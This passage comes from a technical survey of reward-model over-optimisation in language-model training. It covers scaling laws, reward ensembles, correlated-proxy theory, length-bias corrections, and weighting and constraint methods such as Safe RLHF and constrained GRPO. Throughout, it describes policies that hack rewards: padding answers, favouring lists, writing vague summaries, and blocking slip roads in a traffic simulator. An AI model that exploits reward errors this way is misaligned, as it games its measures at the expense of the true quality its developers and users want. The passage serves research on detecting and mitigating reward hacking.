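The classic measurements of over-optimisation are for a single reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

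They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score was still rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

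$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves early on, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20, and falls back to zero at a divergence of about 148. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak gain to 3.1 and moves it to a divergence of about 106.

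Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Policy size had little effect on the turning point, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from reward models extrapolating badly to unfamiliar answers. They infer this from the fall itself. If a proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high score would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise on average. Their example of bad extrapolation is a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better and keeps applying the rule to lengths where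 it no longer holds.

New ratings can correct this because they train the reward model on what the policy now writes. If a developer collects new ratings and retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal distances, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

The gold model is also a limitation because it may share a bias with the proxies. A policy that exploits that bias gets a higher gold score too, so the curves can fail to show over-optimisation that people would notice.

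### The turning point of a composite reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the question to a sum of rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. To approximate human judgement, they averaged several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety.

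When a model was trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The reward value at the peak is called the proxy point. A smooth surface was then fitted to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and its highest point was at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between the rewards strongly influences where a composite reward stops helping. That is plausible, because pushing one reward up also moves any reward correlated with it. But the experiment used only one pair of rewards and didn't vary the correlation between them. The joint peak also belongs to the fitted surface, and no training run reached it. The evidence does support a more modest conclusion, that a developer can't safely find each reward's limit separately and then assume those limits still apply when training on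 the sum. (Their method for keeping each reward near its limit belongs with other constrained methods.)

### What ensembles of reward models can fix

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose, whose scores the developer combines. It works best when the members make different mistakes. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an error with the same variance as quality. If the errors are normally distributed, half of any rise in a single model's score is real on average. For $k$ models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average score has an error variance of

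$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of one model. With five models and independent errors, 83% of a rise in the average is real. With an error correlation of 0.5, the figure is 63%, and even an unlimited number of models would only raise it to 67%.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five models. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

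$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5) - \lambda\,\text{var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

If four of five models give a bad answer a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7, the mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1. A better answer that gets 2.5 from every model would rank below the bad one under the mean but above it under the other two rules. But if all five models mistakenly give the bad answer 7, it scores 7 under every rule.

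Coste and colleagues used a setup similar to Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five reward models had the same training data and pretrained starting point, and differed only in random seed. In some experiments, the team reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. (The abstract gives a maximum of 70%.) The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

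With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

### The errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

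The 25 models performed similarly on data like their training data. The largest ones predicted human preferences between summaries with 71.4% accuracy and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But given 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time. As reinforcement learning changed the policy, the reward models' scores for its answers agreed less and less.

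This growing disagreement is useful, because an ensemble can only catch an error that some of its members don't make. For best-of-$n$ summaries, these are the win rates over the policy before optimisation, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

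The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it probably shares some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with PaLM-2, a language model that hadn't been trained on that data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM-2 detected more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning than the first judge had.

Training also changed how the policies wrote. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long and copied much more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary is less likely to contain a mistake, but it's also less useful.

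Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not prevent any of this. All the members associated these features, including lists, with quality, although the raters hadn't noticeably preferred lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from their training data, where every member may extrapolate the same way.

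Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion is probably a better guide to real training than Coste and colleagues'. Coste and colleagues measured quality with the same gold model that had labelled the training data, so a policy that exploited the gold model's biases would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and examined the text itself. For a developer who combines different rewards, the lesson is to look at where each reward's errors come from. A preference model and a rubric judge may both favour long, well-organised answers, whereas the result of a test suite doesn't depend on how an explanation looks.

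### A formal account of correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this problem by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

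One example that fits the definition is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes the cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while everyone else waits indefinitely. The correlation held for ordinary driving, in which cars hardly ever block a slip road.

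Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. For a language model that writes one response $y$ to a prompt, let $\Delta$ be the change in average true reward relative to the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ the change in average proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

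Like the KL divergence, $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy. The theorem applies only if the base policy can produce every response that the new policy can.

The invented answers illustrate the bound. The proxy is the average of the two models' scores. Suppose the base policy writes the 1,200-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, never writes the 800-word one, and writes the other four equally often. The proxy's correlation with true quality is still 0.945. The table compares two policies, each of which always gives the same answer.

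| New policy | Proxy gain | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 400 words | +1.29 | 3 | at least +0.76 | +1.34 |
| Always 1,200 words | +8.20 | 999 | at least −2.26 | −2.23 |

The 1,200-word policy has a much larger proxy gain but a large loss in true reward, which the theorem can't rule out. Rare answers barely affect the correlation, however bad they are. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, points out that behaviour the reference policy never shows can have an arbitrarily low true reward without affecting the correlation at all.

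Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the usual KL penalty on the proxy reward with one based on $\chi^2$. In the example, the KL divergence is 1.4 for the 400-word policy and 6.9 for the 1,200-word one, a much smaller difference than between their $\chi^2$ values of 3 and 999. A $\chi^2$ penalty therefore penalises a policy much more heavily for giving answers that the base policy almost never gives.

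In the language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse but improved the policy only slightly. The 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27.

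A developer can treat a weighted sum of rewards as a single proxy and apply the theorem to it. Adding a reward with independent errors raises $r$ and makes the bound less strict, while adding one with the same errors as the existing rewards hardly changes either. In practice, nobody knows $r$ exactly, because measuring it requires the true reward.

### Two ways to correct length bias

The best-known error that reward models share is favouring longer answers. Human raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes because they contain more useful information and sometimes because they look more thorough. A reward model trained on the ratings can't easily distinguish these reasons, and adding words is an easy way for a policy to raise its score.

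*ODIN* (2024), from researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland, splits the reward model's output into a quality score and a length score. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \left|\text{Corr}(r_{\text{quality}}, \text{length})\right| - \text{Corr}(r_{\text{length}}, \text{length})$$

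Another loss keeps the weights that produce the two scores as different as possible. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy only on the quality score.

On test data, this reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, as measured by Kendall's tau, and lowered overall accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results look less complete when the test pairs are split by which answer people preferred:

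| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN was still wrong more often than right. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. If they preferred the shorter one in all the rest, the table implies that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Reward scores that have almost no correlation with length across different prompts can apparently still favour longer answers when the answers are to the same prompt, as they are in GRPO's comparisons.

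Even so, policies trained with ODIN did better in GPT-4's evaluation than policies with responses of similar length trained with the ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. Eight college students who compared a smaller set of responses also preferred ODIN's. A fixed length penalty is harder to tune because the relationship between reward and length changes with the policy.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. If most of the scores favour long answers, the total will too. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

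$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

It chooses each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has zero Spearman rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses.

This correction is easy to apply to an existing set of scores, but it depends on the reference data. Once the policy writes longer answers than those in UltraFeedback, the correlation between score and length may return. The correction can also remove real quality. On the four ordinary answers in the invented example, quality rises exactly in line with length, so removing everything that correlates with length would leave all four with the same score. ODIN has the same problem, because correlation alone doesn't distinguish a useful extra paragraph from padding.

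Correcting for length may not stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still fell with further optimisation, and the correction may have made the fall worse. The policy may have started exploiting something other than length.

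### Evidence from 2026

Recent work supports the view that different evaluators can share errors, but it is little help in estimating how much an ensemble would improve a current model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a theoretical paper, reviews the earlier experiments and concludes that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors once optimisation begins. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement within an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual errors. Penalising disagreement can't work well when that relationship is weak.

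The 2026 paper on robust optimisation compares its methods with an ensemble of five reward models, all built from the same pretrained model, Pythia-70M. Ensembles that share a pretrained model were the less diverse kind in Eisenstein's experiments, and 70 million parameters is a tiny fraction of the size of current reward models. The gains that Coste and Eisenstein measured in 2023 may therefore be larger or smaller today.

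Newer reward models may also share biases unrelated to length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studies persistent biases in reward models, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and tests whether scores depend on how closely a response matches a particular language model's style. If several reward models favoured the same style, a policy could raise all their scores by imitating it.

The clearest recent evidence for rubric judges comes from the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A judge from the same family as the training judge missed most of the drop in the physician score, so adding a second judge from that family would probably not have helped.

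## Setting weights and constraints

Even if every reward were accurate, developers would still have to decide how much each one counts. They usually choose a weight for each reward before training. They can also set a minimum for some rewards, or let the training algorithm change the weights as it goes.

### What a weighted sum can select

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and two rewards score them (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weights make the third, balanced answer the best. With equal weights and a group containing one of each answer, GRPO gives the balanced answer an advantage of −1.15 and the other two +0.58 each. Normalising each reward first doesn't help, because it only changes the weights and shifts every total by the same amount.

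Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A policy that alternates between the two extreme answers averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced answer on both rewards. If only averages matter, rejecting the balanced answer is correct. But a user sees one answer at a time. If the rewards stand for helpfulness and safety, the alternating policy gives a helpful but dangerous answer half the time and a safe but useless one the other half. Many developers would rather have the balanced answer. Selecting it requires a rule other than a weighted sum, such as scoring each answer by the lower of its two rewards, which gives the extreme answers 0 and the balanced answer 0.4.

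*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects to fixed weights because they can't reach every part of the Pareto front. Maximising a weighted sum finds the points where a straight line touches the front from outside, so it misses any part that curves inwards. The geometry is correct, but it matters less for language models than it seems to, because a policy samples its answers and can mix any two of them. If the network can represent those mixtures, they fill in the inward curves. For example, if two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rewards, giving each one half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both rewards than an answer with equal scores in the dip between them.

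A weighted sum also can't be used to select a particular mixture of the two extreme answers. Every mixture has the same total when the weights are equal, while with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 the best policy gives the first answer every time.

### What the weights and the KL penalty each do

A KL penalty makes this sudden switch gradual. As in Lambert's derivation, the best policy $\pi^\star$ is then the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(\sum_k w_k r_k/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so the probabilities sum to one.

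To see why, substitute $\pi^\star$ into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is at its largest, zero, only when the policy equals $\pi^\star$.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^\star(a)}{\pi^\star(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta}\big(r_k(a) - r_k(b)\big)$$

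The ratios between the weights determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss on another. The penalty strength $\beta$ determines how far the policy moves from the reference model to raise the total. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$. (Under GRPO, doubling every weight does nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so the developer has to change $\beta$ instead.)

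Suppose the reference model gives the balanced answer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The best policies are then as follows.

| Weights | $\beta$ | Answer (1, 0) | Answer (0, 1) | Answer (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

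With the stronger penalty, the balanced answer stays the most common because the reference model gives it a higher probability. With the weaker penalty, a small change in the weights reduces the second answer from 49% to almost zero. Lowering $\beta$ therefore makes the result more sensitive to the weights.

The penalty can't correct a reward that is wrong about ordinary answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and a true reward that starts at 0.31. When the measured reward overrated rare, bad outputs, stronger optimisation raised the true reward to about 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40, so a moderate penalty would have helped. When the largest error was on the most common output, the true reward fell from the start.

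### An easy reward at half the weight

In practice, lowering a reward's weight may change very little. Liu and colleagues tested this in their mathematics experiments, where the length reward was easier to earn than the correctness reward. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness reward fell.

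They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a weight of 1 on correctness and four different weights on length. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Weight on length | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, over the limit | GDPO, accuracy | GDPO, over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

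Halving the weight changed the share of overlong answers by less than one percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it, and the increase was small compared with the untrained model's 85.6%. But GRPO's accuracy rose with each reduction in the weight, so lower weights may have had a benefit that the length figures don't reflect.

A simple calculation shows why the difficulty of an objective matters as well as its weight. Suppose a long answer to a problem is correct with probability $p_L$ and a short one with probability $p_S$. If length has a weight of $w$, a long answer earns $p_L$ on average and a short one earns $p_S + w$. The short answer is better whenever

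$$w > p_L - p_S$$

If extra reasoning raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%, every weight above 0.3 favours the short answer. Weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 then lead to the same behaviour, and 0.25 leads to the opposite. On problems where extra reasoning adds only five points, even a weight of 0.25 is far too high to protect it. (This applies to a sum of raw rewards. GDPO's normalisation moves the break-even point.)

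A policy probably also learns an easy objective faster because the objective is much the same on every prompt. Once the policy learns to write less, it earns the length reward everywhere, whereas the reasoning that solves one problem may not help with the next. A lower weight makes the policy learn length more slowly, but if it can master the reward in 100 steps, it still has plenty of time to do so.

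Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap between the weights has to be large enough to make up for the gap in difficulty. Developers rarely know in advance how large a gap in weights they need, and have to train several models to find out.

### Replacing a weight with a threshold

Constrained training lets the developer set a threshold for a score instead of a weight. The policy is trained to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another score, the cost, at or below the threshold. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below.

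Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this to helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The team trained a reward model on the first set of comparisons and a cost model on the second, using the safety labels so that harmful answers would have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. They then used PPO to solve

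$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $-d$ is the threshold. After each policy update, they changed the multiplier by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

using a moving average of recent costs. In their third round of training, the threshold was −3, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $\lambda$ started at 1. An average cost of −1 would raise $\lambda$ to 1.08 in one update, and an average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.92. They also divided the policy's loss by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier wouldn't make the whole update larger.

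Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's changing weight on the cost with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation. This doesn't prove that a changing weight is better than the right fixed one. Once the multiplier settles, training has the same objective as it would with a fixed weight of that size, and they tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The practical advantage is that the algorithm searches for the weight during a single run.

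The developer still has to choose the threshold, the starting multiplier and its learning rate, and Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds. They first used a threshold of 0, which is the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe answers. They later used −3, which has no such obvious meaning. The threshold also applies only to the average cost, so a policy with 90% of its answers at −4 and 10% at +6 meets the −3 threshold exactly, even though that 10% is unsafe.

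Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, just as choosing a weight does. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a multiplier in a method that trains directly on preference pairs. Loosening the cost threshold raised helpfulness but lowered harmlessness, and the researchers chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance.

The multiplier also has to change during training for the threshold to matter. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its training as a constrained problem but keeps the multipliers fixed. Its derivation shows that the thresholds then become a constant with no effect on the policy, so training optimizes an ordinary weighted sum and nothing enforces the constraint.

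Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for a different purpose in 2023, to stop each reward near its proxy point, the value beyond which further increases made the text worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reproduces the method with a single learned reward model. The paper first trains policies without a KL penalty and compares the reward with a trusted "gold" score to find the proxy point. The constrained run then keeps the policy close to its starting point while requiring the reward to hit that value. The multiplier on this constraint must be able to change sign, so that training can lower a reward that has gone too high. The method requires a trusted evaluation and at least one extra training run before the main one.

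### Constrained training with GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapted the multiplier to GRPO. Each cost is 1 if a rollout breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the threshold is simply the share of rollouts allowed to break it. This avoids the problem of very safe answers making up for harmful ones. The weight $\lambda_R$ on the main reward and the multipliers $\lambda_k$ on the costs always add up to 1, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

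$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i} - \text{mean}(C_k)}{\text{std}(C_k)}$$

If 5% of rollouts break a rule and the threshold is 1%, that rule's multiplier increases in proportion to the difference of 0.04.

Normalising each signal separately, as GDPO does, matters more when the algorithm adjusts the weights than when they are fixed. Without it, a rule that few rollouts break would have little influence on the update, and the algorithm might raise that rule's multiplier a lot before the policy's behaviour changed.

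Girgis and colleagues also object that adding the signals before normalizing them makes them all share one divisor, so changing one signal's multiplier alters the balance between the others. This can happen across a batch, because each group has its own divisor, but not within a single group, where the divisor scales every signal equally.

The method was tested on GSM8K, with brevity as the main reward and constraints on correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer. The reported results also include a version that adds the signals before normalising.

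| Model size | Measure | GDPO | Constrained, added first | Constrained, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Correct | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| | Average tokens | 297 | 247 | 293 |
| 3B | Correct | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| | Average tokens | 330 | 335 | 350 |
| 7B | Correct | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| | Average tokens | 127 | 120 | 257 |

The result for the smallest model is the most convincing, because its answers were more accurate than GDPO's without being longer. The 7B model gained 11.9 points but wrote twice as much, so it may just have reached a different trade-off between accuracy and length, which GDPO might also have reached with a larger weight on correctness. A constrained version of PPO did slightly better on correctness at that size, with 89.1%, but it used 328 tokens and required training a second network.

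A trained model can still violate a constraint. In a driving test with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, Girgis and colleagues required the car to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. After training, it did so in 92.8% of ordinary scenes and 83.0% of harder ones. With the better of two sets of hand-tuned weights, the figures were lower, at 76.5% and 73.1%. But if a threshold is too strict for the policy to meet, the constraint's multiplier keeps rising until the main reward hardly affects training.

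Researchers disagree about how to normalise rewards under constraints. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing impaired speech, normalises the reward and the constraint separately before applying an adaptive multiplier. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation because this division changes the gradient of the constrained problem. It trains agents to work within several possible budgets and gives each budget its own multiplier, which rises when the share of runs that overspend exceeds a set rate.

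Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't solve the original problem exactly, but argue that it is more stable. Like fixed weights, it suits rewards in arbitrary units better than costs measured in a real unit, such as money.

### Weights that change during training

Other methods change the weights without any threshold. Lu and colleagues propose two. The simpler one keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a bonus when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front:

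$$\text{bonus} = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

Here $HV$ is the hypervolume, the volume of the region of scores that at least one saved version of the model matches or beats on every objective. Suppose two versions score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), which together cover an area of 0.47. A new version with (0.7, 0.6) raises the area to 0.51, so $\Delta HV$ is 0.04 and the bonus is 0.56. A version that adds no area gets a bonus of 0.5.

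The bonus is the same for every rollout, so it doesn't change the balance between the objectives. In standard GRPO it has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Lu and colleagues report that it raised GRPO's average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% with one set of weights and lowered it from 83.2% to 82.5% with another. If they used the standard division, both changes probably come from variation between runs.

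Their other method changes the weights themselves. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each objective, then updates the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

and rescales them to add up to 1. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests that the policy still has much to learn, or if it points in the same direction as the others.

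Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using weights that changed during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a policy quickly learns to be brief. With GRPO, the changing weights gave averages of 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. The most accurate fixed weights in the same experiment gave the same accuracy, with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.95.

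However, fixed weights did much better in the team's hypervolume experiment, which used the same model and problems. There, the weights that emphasised conciseness and clarity gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97. That run used a constant learning rate, whereas the gradient experiment used a decaying one and practically switched off clipping. With the other two algorithms tested, the best fixed weights from the hypervolume experiment also roughly matched the gradient method's accuracy and used fewer tokens. Most of the gradient method's reported gain may therefore come from training the fixed-weight baselines with unfavourable settings.

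This method doesn't require the developer to state any priorities, but that is also a weakness, because the gradients then determine the priorities. The developer still chooses the rewards, the starting weights, $\eta$, $\mu$ and the learning-rate schedule. Lu and colleagues found little benefit from the method with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

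*SAW* (2026) starts from the same observation that policies learn some rewards sooner than others. Once a policy has learned a reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise, which GDPO's normalisation doesn't remove, so SAW changes the weights according to the stage of learning. It avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective because that needs several extra passes through the model at every step, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

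### When gradients conflict

Two objectives conflict at a given step if the dot product of their gradients is negative. A small step along either gradient then makes the other objective worse. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are $g_1 = (4, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, whose dot product is −3. With equal weights, the update follows their average, (1.5, 1), which improves the first objective and harms the second.

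The multi-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

Unless the result is zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. Another approach is projection, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For the first gradient, the rule is

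$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

and the second gradient gets the same treatment before the two are averaged. The table compares these rules with Lu and colleagues' weight update, starting from equal weights and with $\eta/\mu$ set to 0.1. The last two columns give the rate at which each objective initially improves.

| Rule | Weights on $g_1$ and $g_2$ | First objective | Second objective |
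|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 and 0.50 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Lu and colleagues' update | 0.82 and 0.18 | +13.4 | −2.1 |
| MGDA | 0.20 and 0.80 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Projection | 0.59 and 1.25 | +6.2 | +0.7 |

The choice of rule determines which objective the policy gives up. Lu and colleagues' update reduces the weight on the objective with the smaller gradient when the two conflict, which would be dangerous if that objective were safety. MGDA protects the second objective but loses most of the progress on the first. All four rules amount to weighted sums of the gradients, with weights that can change at every step.

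MGDA can also stall. The shortest combination is never longer than the shortest individual gradient. Once the policy has learned one objective and that objective's gradient is close to zero, the whole update is too. An easy length reward could therefore stop the policy from learning to reason.

There is little evidence from language models. PAMA, which He and Maghsudi published in 2025, applies MGDA's principle to them. According to Lu and colleagues, its own tests covered only pairs of simple objectives, such as positive sentiment and longer film reviews. When Lu and colleagues used it for mathematics with GRPO, it averaged 36% accuracy and about 1,935 tokens, compared with at least 83% accuracy for fixed weights. Stalling could explain this result, but so could a mistake in their implementation, which they had to write themselves because PAMA's code wasn't public.

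Developers still have to make some choices by hand when using these methods. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its gradient by 10 and changes MGDA's weights, so the developer has to choose a sensible scale for each reward. To save computation, Lu and colleagues calculated gradients only for the model's middle layers, a choice that could also affect the result. Each gradient is also an estimate from a limited number of rollouts, so two objectives can appear to conflict at one step by chance.

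## Counting one reward only when another is satisfied

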